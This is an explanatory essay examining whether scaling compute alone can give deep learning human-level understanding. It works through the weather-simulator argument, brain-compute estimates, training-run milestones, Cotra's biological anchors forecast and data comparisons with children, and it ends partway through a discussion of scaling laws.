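# Whether scaling compute alone will give deep learning human-level understanding, and the weather-simulator argument against it

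## What is claimed for scale, and what is the argument from weather simulators?

Deep learning is the method behind most of today's artificial intelligence. It uses neural networks, which are programs built from many simple numerical units that adjust to examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Since about 2012, developers have made these networks larger and trained them on more powerful computers, and the results have kept improving. Some people conclude that running today's methods with as much computation as a human brain uses will produce human-level intelligence without further invention. Others argue that more computation will only sharpen the correlations a network has picked up, just as a faster computer makes a weather simulator more accurate but never makes it understand the weather.

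In this debate, compute means the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. Both sides agree that more compute helps. Even Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of deep learning's best-known critics, partly credits growth in computing power and data with first making the technique practical (*Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, 2018). The dispute is over whether more compute is enough for human-level understanding, and people often cite evidence that it helps as if that settled the question.

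### How training works

A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, describe training as a loop that starts with random parameters. For each example, the network makes a prediction, a formula scores the error to give the loss, and a learning algorithm changes the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. After training, the developers measure the loss on examples they had held back, because a network that had only memorised its training data would do badly on them.

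For many tasks, people have to label the training examples by hand. Language models can learn from unlabeled text because they are trained to predict the next word, which the text already contains. Given "the cat jumped on the", a model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and training compares this prediction with the word that follows in the document. OpenAI trained GPT-3, the language model it announced in May 2020, on this task alone, using a large body of internet text.

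Researchers count compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic steps, and the total for a training run grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of data. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. The essayist Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), gives its training compute as 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A machine performing a million billion operations a second would take about ten years to do that much computation.

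When parameters, data and compute grow together, the loss falls along a smooth curve. A scaling law is a formula fitted to that curve, usually a power law:

loss = a × Cᵏ

Here C is compute, and a and k are constants that researchers estimate from measurements, with k negative. In the fit that Gwern uses, with C in petaflop/s-days, a is 2.57 and k is −0.048. These values give a loss of about 1.73 for GPT-3 and about 1.24 for a model trained with a thousand times as much compute. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, but so far it has fallen dependably. The formula has no term for abilities, so concluding that a model with a loss of 1.24 would reason like a person requires a further argument.

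### Three versions of the claim

People who say that scale will do the job can mean at least three things:

- The compute-only version: existing methods would reach human-level intelligence if they had as much compute as a human brain.
- The compute-and-data version: existing methods would get there with enough compute and enough data to match.
- The main-driver view: compute accounts for most progress and will go on doing so, but some necessary ideas are still missing.

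The compute-only and compute-and-data versions are both forms of the scale-alone claim, since neither allows for new ideas. The main-driver view is not, and someone who holds it can accept everything the weather comparison is meant to prove. The compute-only version is also hard to separate from the compute-and-data version. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin report that DeepMind's researchers found diminishing returns when extra compute goes into parameters without more data, or into data without more parameters. Giving a model a brain's worth of compute but little data would therefore not be a fair test of scaling.

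The oldest version of the idea is about hardware. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, forecast when available computers would match the brain. By Gwern's account, projections like Moravec's implied that hardware would be cheap enough for insect-level prototypes in the 2010s and for the first sub-human systems in the 2020s. The standard objection, set out in the grant-maker Coefficient Giving's *New report on how much computational power it takes*, is that a computer also needs the right software, which might be very hard to create. Moravec and Kurzweil both recognised this and had further arguments in response, so it would be unfair to attribute to them the view that compute alone is enough.

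In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation far outperform methods that build in human knowledge. This happened in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton's explanation is that the price of computation falls exponentially, but researchers tend to plan as though their supply were fixed, and building in knowledge by hand seems worthwhile only over the length of a typical project. He also argues that the contents of minds are too complex to write in by hand, and recommends building in only the "meta-methods" that can discover such complexity. His advice leaves open whether methods beyond those of 2019 are needed, so it fits the main-driver view at least as well as the scale-alone claim.

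Gwern went further a year later, after GPT-3. Gwern's "strong scaling hypothesis" is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they need only train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. Gwern supports this by looking at what a model still has to learn as its error falls. For a model that predicts text one character at a time, error can be measured in bits, and random guessing gives an error of 8 bits per character. Learning letter frequencies reduces this to about 5, spelling to 3 or 4, and associations between words to just under 3. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense. People doing the same task get to about 0.7.

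Gwern argues that the remaining gap consists of everything that takes thought, such as whether ice cream melts or freezes in a freezer, whether a character who died ten sentences ago can speak, or what a dozen schemers at a dinner each believe about the others. Such mistakes hardly affect the average. A model that always chooses correctly between "he" and "she" gains less than 0.02 bits per character over one that chooses at random. But on this argument, a model can eliminate all these mistakes only by understanding what the text is about.

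Gwern admits that this reasoning had long seemed too much like a magic trick. It shows that a model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, but leaves open whether any feasible model could reach that loss. The necessary text might not exist, or networks of any size might learn only surface patterns. GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind because the loss kept falling as predicted and because the model could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its input, which nobody had designed it to do.

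The same essay attributes a "weak scaling hypothesis" to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. This is the main-driver view that researchers must find the right algorithms piece by piece, using compute as the tool for finding them. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin use "weak" and "strong" differently. Their weak hypothesis is only that loss falls as a power of compute, which they consider testable but of little interest by itself. Their strong hypothesis is that new abilities emerge as loss falls, which they consider untestable until its supporters name in advance which abilities will appear and when.

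By 2022 the idea had become a slogan. Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, wrote that AI was "all about scale now" and that "The Game is Over!", in a thread that Marcus quotes and attacks in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*. De Freitas listed the remaining work as bigger models, but also more efficient computation, "smarter memory" and innovative data, among other things. Some of those are improvements in method, so his programme was less extreme than the slogan. In May 2022 the computer scientist Alex Dimakis made a more definite forecast that could be tested, in posts that The Next Web reproduced with some scorn. He expected that "scale and existing methods alone" could produce a system that passes for human in a ten-minute chat, and proposed to call this human-level intelligence at a short timescale.

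### The first objections

Marcus's reply to de Freitas gave examples of errors and made a point about induction. DALL-E 2, a program that draws pictures from descriptions, could draw an astronaut on a horse but had trouble with a red cube on top of a blue cube. Critics had described such failures in neural networks since 1988, and Marcus took them as a sign that something basic was missing. His point about induction was that a strategy's success on some problems does not guarantee that it will solve them all. The examples become outdated as new systems replace the ones that made the errors. The point about induction does not depend on any particular system, but it gives no positive reason to expect scaling to fail, and Marcus acknowledged that scaling "might" still work.

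The psychologist Steven Pinker separated two questions. The scientific question is whether people think and speak in the way that GPT-3 produces text. The engineering question is whether enlarging such models is a good route to humanlike AI. The answers can differ, since an aeroplane can outdo a bird while working differently. Pinker had strong evidence on the scientific question. GPT-3 needed about half a trillion words of training, which Pinker equates to 10,000 years of continuous speech, whereas children talk quite well after three years. By Pinker's own distinction, though, this bears only indirectly on the engineering question. Pinker's main complaint there was that huge training sets at best compensate for the lack of a world model, an internal representation of how things are and how they change.

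Pinker also doubted that "general intelligence" names anything a system could approach, since intelligence is always relative to a goal and an environment. In a follow-up exchange on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, he compared the hope of reaching it through scaling to the idea that anabolic steroids could be scaled up to give someone superpowers because they add speed and strength. The comparison assumes what is in dispute, because nobody has seen superpowers, whereas human-level ability exists and runs on a physical brain.

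### The argument from weather simulators

What these objections mostly lack is a reason why more compute should be unable, in principle, to supply the missing ingredient. The weather-simulator argument tries to give one. It circulates without a recognised author or a standard wording, and a well-known 2019 catalogue of published arguments, AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, does not contain it. In numbered form it runs:

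1. Training a neural network fits correlations in data.
2. More compute makes the fit more accurate and changes nothing in kind.
3. Weather simulators show this pattern: on faster computers they forecast better, and they grasp the weather no more than before.
4. Understanding differs in kind from accurate correlation.
5. So scale alone will not produce understanding.

If premises 1, 2 and 4 are true, the conclusion follows without premise 3, the weather comparison. Premise 3 makes premise 2 more believable by pointing to a familiar machine for which it seems obvious. If the comparison fails, premise 2 might still be true, but it would need other support. The conclusion leaves room for machines that understand by some new method, and for compute to be very useful to them. Asya Bergal, in *Reasons you might think human-level AI is unlikely to happen soon* (2020), separates claims that current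 methods are fundamentally insufficient from claims that they will prove too difficult or expensive to extend to human-level AI. The weather argument is a claim of the first kind, like the more familiar objection that networks cannot build causal models, so a larger budget would not answer it.

Premise 1 still has defenders. The blogger kripken (2026) quotes a preprint's claim that neural networks, as enhanced statistical models, "can only but provide correlations", and replies that there is much truth in this scepticism but that networks can do more. Part of the difficulty is that "correlation" is ambiguous. If it means a simple association, such as "Washington" tending to appear near "Jefferson", premise 1 looks too strong, because a network can also compute elaborate functions of its input. Premise 1 is nearly true by definition if the word covers any regularity that helps prediction.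 But those regularities include ones that come from arithmetic, grammar and physics, and it is much less clear that a system that had captured all of them would fall short of understanding. The argument needs to use the word in the same sense from the first premise to the fourth.

The two sides disagree most directly over Premise 2, since Gwern's case for scale amounts to denying it. A small network trained on text that contains sums can lower its loss by memorising them. No network can store every sum in an internet-sized collection, however, so with enough data and training, the accurate solution that needs the least capacity may be a procedure that adds. The loss would fall throughout, even as the mechanism changed from a lookup table to an algorithm. Whether this happens in real networks, and how far it extends beyond arithmetic, are empirical questions, but the possibility is enough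 to show that greater accuracy does not imply that only the accuracy has changed.

Premise 3 is odd because an ordinary weather simulator does not fit correlations. As Scaruffi (2018) notes in *Intelligence is not Artificial*, forecasters observe current conditions and apply physical laws to them. People wrote those laws into the program, and a faster computer applies the same laws in more detail. Training, by contrast, uses compute to change a network's parameters, and so what the network calculates. The published argument closest to the weather argument even contrasts meteorology with statistical prediction. In an interview with Katz (2012), *Noam Chomsky on Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong*, the linguist Noam Chomsky imagined predicting tomorrow's weather from statistics alone, with yesterday's weather in Cleveland as one input and constant correction against results. He said the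 approximation could become very good, but meteorologists "want to understand how it's working". Chomsky was contrasting two ideas of success in science, and his complaint was about what researchers learn from such a model rather than what the model will be able to do.

Two other arguments in this debate also use weather, but the weather-simulator argument doesn't depend on either. The first is that forecasts have improved far more slowly than computers, so perhaps machine intelligence will too. That would make human-level AI late or expensive, but compute could still be enough in the end. The second is the philosopher John Searle's remark that a simulated storm leaves nobody wet, which is about whether a simulation of thinking is really thinking, whatever it can do.

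### Understanding as performance and as an inner state

Premise 4 depends on what understanding is. In one sense, understanding something means being able to explain it, apply it to other subjects, and handle cases unlike any seen before. In another sense, it is the inner grasp or experience of meaning that is supposed to lie behind those abilities. A person normally has both, so people rarely need to distinguish them in everyday speech.

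A forecast of what AI will be able to do depends mainly on performance, and AI Impacts compiled its catalogue of arguments on that basis. It defined human-level AI, roughly, as machines that can accomplish every task unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. It left out arguments that a machine might do all this and still lack some internal feature. Its reason, for which it cited the philosopher David Chalmers, was that systems with apparently intelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were truly conscious or intelligent.

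Critics of scale have often accepted behavioural tests of understanding. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist and Marcus's co-author, said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019) that a program would show striking progress towards understanding if it could answer science questions that are easy for people and hard for computers, or if it could read a simple story or watch a film and then answer questions about it. The investor Naval (2021), in *More Compute Power Doesn’t Produce AGI*, argued that GPT-3 had no underlying model of reality, and that asking it "why" about its own output would expose this because its answers would stop making sense. Both claims are about behaviour, so better behaviour would count against them.

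It is often less clear which sense the weather argument uses. If premise 4 is about an inner state, the conclusion could be true of a system that explains, transfers and discovers as well as any person, so it would give no reason to expect AI to stall. If premise 4 is about performance, the argument predicts that AI systems will keep failing where correlations from the training data no longer apply, however much compute developers add. That prediction could be wrong, and the performance version is the one worth testing in a dispute about the future of AI.

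World models complicate the division a little. They are internal, but researchers can look for them, and a system that had one should cope better with situations unlike those it was trained on (out of distribution). Evidence about a network's internal workings is therefore relevant to its performance too, even if no one knows whether the network has subjective experience.

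## How much computing is brain-scale, and what happened when training reached it?

Testing the compute-only version of the scale-alone claim requires a figure for the brain's compute. One option is the number of operations per second that a computer would need to do what a brain does, which applies to running a finished system. Adding that number up over the years a person spends learning gives a second figure, which applies to training. Researchers have to estimate both indirectly because neurons do not do floating-point arithmetic.

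### Operations per second

Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, send short electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along a branching fibre to junctions with other neurons, called synapses, where it makes each receiving neuron more or less likely to produce a spike. One way to estimate the brain's compute is to multiply the rate at which spikes arrive at synapses by the number of arithmetic operations assumed for each arrival.

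Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and relied mainly on this method. The summary published by Coefficient Giving starts with a brain of about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. If each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, synapses receive 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes a second in total. At 1 to 100 FLOP per spike received, that comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks this range probably also covers the synaptic changes involved in learning, and that the brain's other signals, many of them slower or less precise, add little. He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%.

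Ray Kurzweil used the same method with a much higher firing rate. According to a 2015 essay by the machine learning researcher Tim Dettmers, Kurzweil multiplied the number of neurons by the connections per neuron and by about 200 spikes a second. With 100 billion neurons and 1,000 connections each, that gives 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, the figure Kurzweil published in 1999.

The alternative is to find a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scale up the computing that job takes. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, chose the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It sends signals about roughly a million patches of the image, about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement in one patch, so matching the retina takes 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000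 times as large, so matching all of it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

The weak point is the assumption that the retina only detects edges and movement, when it also anticipates motion and adapts to changes in light, among other things. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully need perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina alone, and scaling those figures up gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence that the spike-counting range is too low. But the networks may do far more arithmetic than necessary, and the retina is more specialised than most of the brain.

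Dettmers estimated a much higher figure, about 10²¹ FLOP/s, and considered that a lower bound. He argued that counting spikes misses most of the brain's computation, because dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs, produce spikes of their own, and neurons can learn without firing. He modelled each neuron as something like a small image-recognition network, and concluded that a technological singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence, was unlikely this century.

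Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, objected in 2021 to how this calculation multiplies its terms. It pairs every synapse on a neuron with every dendritic branch of that neuron, and repeats this for several recent moments, though most synapses are nowhere near the branch they are paired with. A program could total the contributions of the synapses on each branch and pass that total on, so the numbers of synapses and branches would be added instead of multiplied. It could also keep a running record of the neuron's state and skip the many synapses that are silent at any moment. Byrnes thought these changes would cut the total about 50,000-fold, but warned against treating the reduced total as his own estimate.

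His reply removes the reason to think 10²¹ is a minimum. The true figure could still be that high, and Carlsmith mentions a detailed model of single neurons that might imply a similar figure for the whole brain.

The amount of computing needed to simulate a brain is evidence of how much would be enough, but the minimum could be far lower. Carlsmith compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge to find out whether you have enough to build another. That many bricks would be enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

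By 2020 ordinary hardware had reached the lower estimates. A single V100, a chip that cost about $10,000, could do up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer did about 4 × 10¹⁷. Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) had forecast that cheap machines would reach this level in the 2020s, and by his own estimate of the brain's computing power he was right. But there was no human-level software for them to run. In deep learning that software has to come from training, so the lifetime figure matters more than the per-second one.

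### A lifetime of learning

A billion seconds is about 32 years. A brain working at Carlsmith's central figure for that long does:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP

The total depends much more on the per-second figure than on the choice of age, since stopping at 16 only halves it. In *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, Sohl-Dickstein (2025) assumed that every synapse does a thousand operations per second, whether or not a spike arrives. With 10¹⁵ synapses, that is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or 10²⁷ FLOP over a lifetime. Carlsmith's method counts work at a synapse only when a spike arrives, perhaps once a second or less.

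Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, concluded from the comparison that this much compute was "not sufficient and probably not even necessary" for artificial intelligence, but that human-like compute made human-like behaviour more plausible.

### When training runs got there

Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, estimates training compute from a model's size and data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. When a developer discloses too little for either method, Epoch sometimes estimates compute from the model's benchmark scores. In a test on models with known compute, these benchmark-based estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. They also can't be used as evidence that compute produces ability, because the method assumes that it does.

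The table sets each brain estimate, multiplied by a billion seconds, beside the first training runs to reach it.

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s | FLOP in 10⁹ seconds | First training runs at that scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, from the retina | 10¹⁴ | 10²³ | AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, 2017 |
| Carlsmith, central figure | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | Large language models, about the end of 2021 |
| Kurzweil, 200 spikes a second | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4, 2023 |
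| Carlsmith, top of the spike-counting range | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | Grok-3, February 2025 |
| Sohl-Dickstein, every synapse each millisecond | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁷ | Probably 2026, unconfirmed |
| Dettmers, dendrites included | 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | None |

According to Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models*, the first two training runs past 10²³ FLOP produced programs that played the board game Go better than any person and did nothing else. AlphaGo Zero's only training data was about five million games against itself. GPT-3 passed the same mark in 2020 and could write fluent paragraphs on almost any subject. AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 used similar amounts of compute, and most of the difference in what they could do came from what their developers trained them on.

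Google's PaLM, a language model published in April 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. It could explain some jokes and solved a little under 60% of a standard set of school arithmetic problems. GPT-4, trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, passed a simulated bar exam but was unreliable in work that took many steps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures this by finding the software tasks that a model completes half the time and how long they take a skilled person. That time was about five minutes for GPT-4 and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Epoch roughly estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained with 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than twice as much as GPT-4. That increase cannot easily explain a tenfold gain, so improvements in method must have contributed.

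Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the first model in Epoch's data above 10²⁶, at about 4.6 × 10²⁶. Its successor Grok 4 reached about 5 × 10²⁶ and was still the largest known run in Epoch AI's summary in September 2026. One reason the next step took time was a shortage of chips. GPT-4 had needed about 25,000 of them, whereas a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 of a newer kind, as Epoch's Josh You told Transformer, in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

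Developers have not disclosed any training run above 10²⁷ operations, but outsiders think they have done one. Vladimir Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates about 1.3 × 10²⁷ for the largest models of 2026, probably including Anthropic's Mythos 5. A comment on *My picture of the present in AI* gets about the same figure from chips capable of 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second, running for three months at 40% of full speed. Both estimates depend on guesses about how many chips a company devoted to one model, so they don't confirm each other.

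In August 2025 Sohl-Dickstein thought models would probably solve open problems in theoretical mathematics within about six months, and by late 2026 they had solved many. But they still fell short of people in some ordinary work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of employees (*Our latest work*).

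These dates test the compute-only version of the scale-alone claim only if it specifies how much compute is enough. Anyone who thought that 10²⁴ FLOP was enough for the deep learning of the day was wrong, since PaLM used more than twice that and was far from human-level. Someone who put the threshold at 10²⁷ expected nothing special at 10²⁴, so PaLM's shortcomings are no evidence against that view. Each failure rules out part of the range, but a supporter who never specifies a threshold can always say it is higher. The compute-and-data version has had a weaker test, because none of these runs used anything like the mixture of sights, sounds and actions that a person learns from.

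The thousandfold gap between Carlsmith's central figure and Sohl-Dickstein's also matters less than it seems. Epoch AI's November 2026 figures show that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate it grows a thousandfold in a little over four years. Dettmers's figure of 10³⁰ FLOP is further off. Nesov expects growth to slow and projects that the largest training run of 2031 will use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, still short of that figure.

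### Cotra's biological anchors

The most influential forecast built on such calculations is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written for the same grant-maker as Carlsmith's. It forecasts when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *Biological Anchors*, an explainer by the blogger Scott Alexander, notes that this would probably require a system about as smart as people. Cotra estimated how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods, then projected how fast hardware and methods would improve and spending would grow, to find the year when developers could afford that training.

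Cotra estimated the amount of compute by weighting several comparisons with biology, including the lifetime sum. As Steven Byrnes explains in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), she started from 10²⁴ FLOP and multiplied by a factor centred on 1,000, which gives about 10²⁷. She used the factor partly because many models already needed far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime, and partly because human technologies tend to take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to manufacture as their natural counterparts.

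Even so, Cotra gave this anchor only 5% of the weight, because it implied a large chance that some company could already have trained a transformative model for between $30 million and $1 billion. Many companies could afford that, and none had done it. She thus treated the absence of human-level AI as evidence against the low thresholds but not the high ones.

Cotra put most of the weight on anchors based on the computation needed to train a neural network roughly as powerful as the brain. That amount depends on how long the network has to act before it gets feedback on its performance, and Cotra tried values from seconds to years. The highest anchor, about 10⁴¹ FLOP, was all the computation done by animal nervous systems over the course of evolution. The middle of the combined distribution was roughly 10³⁵ FLOP, and the forecast date fell in the 2050s.

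In his February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander thinks that date was about twenty years too late. He thinks the method held up well and blames the error on one input, the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had based it mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 network had halved about every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate for transformative AI. John Crox later checked the forecast against Epoch's data and found that methods had become about three times as efficient every year, while the forecast had assumed gains of about 30%. Compute itself had grown 3.6-fold a year, so "effective compute" had grown 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold that Cotra had expected.

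GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and 10³⁵ is a trillion times as much. Closing that gap would take about 22 years if compute grew 3.6-fold a year, but about 12 years if it grew 10.7-fold. The full models are more elaborate, but when Crox put Epoch's numbers into a 2023 update of Cotra's model, its date moved from 2043 to 2030.

A date of 2030 matches what many forecasters now believe, but that doesn't show it is right, and Alexander allows that the choice of anchors may have been lucky. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach because he expected some new paradigm to make the calculations irrelevant. Alexander replies that no such shift had occurred by early 2026. But the retrospective gives limited support to the scale-alone claim. On Crox's figures, nearly half of the growth in effective compute, measured in factors of ten, came from better methods. A forecast that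 includes that growth is closer to the main-driver view.

### Whether the brain's compute is relevant at all

All these comparisons assume that the brain's compute is evidence of how much a neural network needs. In his essay on the lifetime anchor, Byrnes supposes, without fully endorsing the idea, that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm fundamentally different from deep learning, which people could understand but nobody has yet worked out. The brain's 10²⁴ FLOP would then be the compute used to run that algorithm. It would be little help in estimating how large a deep neural network must be or how much data it needs, much as a car's fuel consumption is little help in estimating a rocket's.

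On these assumptions, training a language model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP tests nothing about brains. Byrnes thinks the multiplying factor should be well below 1, rather than Cotra's 1,000, because a programmer who understood the algorithm would not have to imitate neurons. In his example, simulating a circuit of 30 neurons that produces a steady rhythm takes a lot of arithmetic, but one line of code with a sine function does the same job. He finds it plausible that training a human-level AI from scratch would cost less than $10 million.

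So Byrnes's scenario contradicts the scale-alone claim while making hardware even less of an obstacle than that claim does. How likely it is depends on how differently the brain learns. When someone in his audience suggested adding evolution's compute to the brain's total, Sohl-Dickstein replied that the human genome compresses to about 700 megabytes, of which at most a few hundred have to do with building the brain. Children can't inherit a trained network, because the genome has no room for the settings of 10¹⁵ synapses. That is a good reason to leave most of evolution's computation out of the total, but it doesn't count against Byrnes, because a few hundred megabytes is ample space for a learning algorithm.

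### A trillion times more compute

One way to handle uncertainty about the brain's computing power is to imagine so much compute that the exact threshold hardly matters. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo did this in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021). He supposed that in 2016 every computer had become a trillion times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match, and asked what people could have built by the end of 2020. A project that used 10²³ FLOP in reality could have used 10³⁵.

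Kokotajlo described five projects that 10³⁵ FLOP might make possible. The first is a game-playing network the size of a human brain, trained on thousands of video games and the text of the internet. The second is a language model with 10¹⁷ parameters that makes calls to copies of itself, as in a large bureaucracy. The third recreates evolution in a virtual world with conditions that favour intelligence, the fourth automates engineering design by running vast numbers of detailed simulations, and the fifth is a simulated brain. Kokotajlo put the chance that transformative AI would result at 90%. He read Cotra's distribution as implying about 50%, since 10³⁵ FLOP was roughly its midpoint, and thought that adopting his estimate would by itself bring her forecast date forward by many years.

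The simulated brain is the purest case of adding compute without understanding. Kokotajlo uses a standard neuron model that requires 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron, or about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for a whole brain. Programmers would scan someone's brain and randomly fill in whatever the scan misses, within biologically plausible limits.

An obvious objection is that a simulation with its details unspecified yields nothing. Kokotajlo partly agrees, and guesses that the first result would be "Probably gibberish". Dettmers had made a related complaint about real brain simulations. They can settle into signals that resemble brain recordings, but this does not show that the signals do anything. He would accept such simulations as evidence about AI if a simulated visual system could recognise pictures.

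The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. If each neuron needs 1.2 million FLOP/s, the whole nervous system would need less than a billion FLOP/s, which a cheap laptop can supply. Yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Researchers did not know enough about what the neurons do, and more compute could not make up for that.

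Kokotajlo's answer is to search for rules that work. Children are also born with largely unorganised connections, and they learn. A simulated year takes about 10²⁵ FLOP, so the budget would cover ten billion such years, enough to try 100,000 variations in each of 100,000 rounds, adjusting the rules along the way. That might work, but it would show that a missing idea can be found with enough compute, not that no idea is missing. The same is true of the virtual evolution.

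Only the game-playing network and the language model come close to the scale-alone claim, and the language model faces a practical limit because it would need 10¹⁷ pieces of training data, thousands of times more than any language model has had. Kokotajlo accepts that unlimited compute would be enough, if only by trying every design, and says the disagreement is about whether a large but finite amount would be enough.

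### A larger primate brain

Supporters of scale can also draw evidence from biology. Humans have very different abilities from other primates, and if their brains differ mainly in size, then size alone may have produced those abilities. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has argued since 2009 that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. She and her colleagues dissolve brain tissue into a liquid and count the cell nuclei in it. They found that an adult man has about 86 billion neurons, roughly the number expected in a primate brain of that mass.

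The relation between brain size and number of neurons differs between groups of animals. In rodents, neurons get larger as the brain gains more of them, so by Herculano-Houzel's calculation a rodent with 86 billion neurons would need a brain of about 35 kilograms. Primate brains can gain neurons without this enlargement. On her account, humans follow the same rule as other primates and have the most neurons because they have the largest brain.

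But a total neuron count is a poor measure of intelligence. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person. Nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement, and the elephant's cerebral cortex has about a third as many neurons as a human's. So it evidently matters where the neurons are and what they connect to. We also can't tell from a cell count whether the learning rules changed between apes and people, or how much of the difference between them comes from language and a long childhood among adults who teach.

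Even if the step from ape to human was only an increase in brain size, evolution was enlarging a design that already worked. A chimpanzee can see, move, remember and plan well enough to survive. The evidence shows that scaling up a suitable architecture can have dramatic results, which makes the scale-alone claim more believable in general. It doesn't show whether today's neural networks are a suitable architecture.

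### How much data a child gets

Critics often point out that neural networks need far more examples than people do. Pinker, for example, compared the amount of text GPT-3 was trained on with the amount of speech a three-year-old has heard, but his comparison counts only words. In 2024, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence, publicised a calculation that also included vision.

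LeCun compared the data used to train a language model with what a four-year-old has seen. The model was trained on 10¹³ tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At two bytes each, that is 2 × 10¹³ bytes, more than a person could read in 100,000 years. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If each of the roughly two million fibres in the two optic nerves carries 10 bytes a second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, some 50 times as much as the model.

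The ratio depends heavily on how much data each optic nerve fibre is assumed to carry. In later versions of the comparison, LeCun assumed one byte a second per fibre and a model trained on 3 × 10¹³ tokens of three bytes each. The child and the model then each receive about 10¹⁴ bytes, so the child no longer has an advantage. Bytes are also a crude measure of what there is to learn, because one moment of vision looks much like the next, whereas people wrote most text to tell someone something. Children who are blind from birth learn to speak and reason, so input from the optic nerve can't be essential.

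LeCun's calculation weakens the claim that children learn from almost nothing. It also suggests that a model trained only on text may lack a kind of data that children get, as well as having less data overall. Recorded video would not supply all of what is missing, because much of what a child sees is a response to something the child has just done.

The supply of data is now also a practical problem for developers. Nesov expects the largest model of 2028 to have 4.5 times less text than it could use well, and the largest model of 2031 to have 15 times less, so developers will have to train on the same text several times. Byrnes expects videos, books and virtual environments to be enough for a brain-like algorithm, with a little experience of the physical world at the end. The claim that scaling compute and data will give deep learning human-level understanding requires both to keep growing,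 and compute has been much easier to buy than data.

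## What does a neural network gain from more compute?

Premise 2 of the weather-simulator argument is that more compute makes a network's fit more accurate but makes no qualitative difference. Scaling laws seem to support this because the loss falls smoothly and predictably with more compute, much as weather forecasts get slightly better with each new computer. They don't settle the question, though, because the loss is an average over a huge number of separate predictions and can fall smoothly even when individual predictions change suddenly. Researchers disagree about how the individual predictions change.

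### What the formula predicts

The one-term power law fitted to GPT-3 relates loss to compute alone, and with enough compute it would predict a loss close to zero. Real text rules that out, since nobody can be certain of the next word in a document. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models at DeepMind and proposed a formula with three terms:

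L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are fitted constants. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The exponents a and b set how fast these two losses shrink as the network and the amount of text grow.

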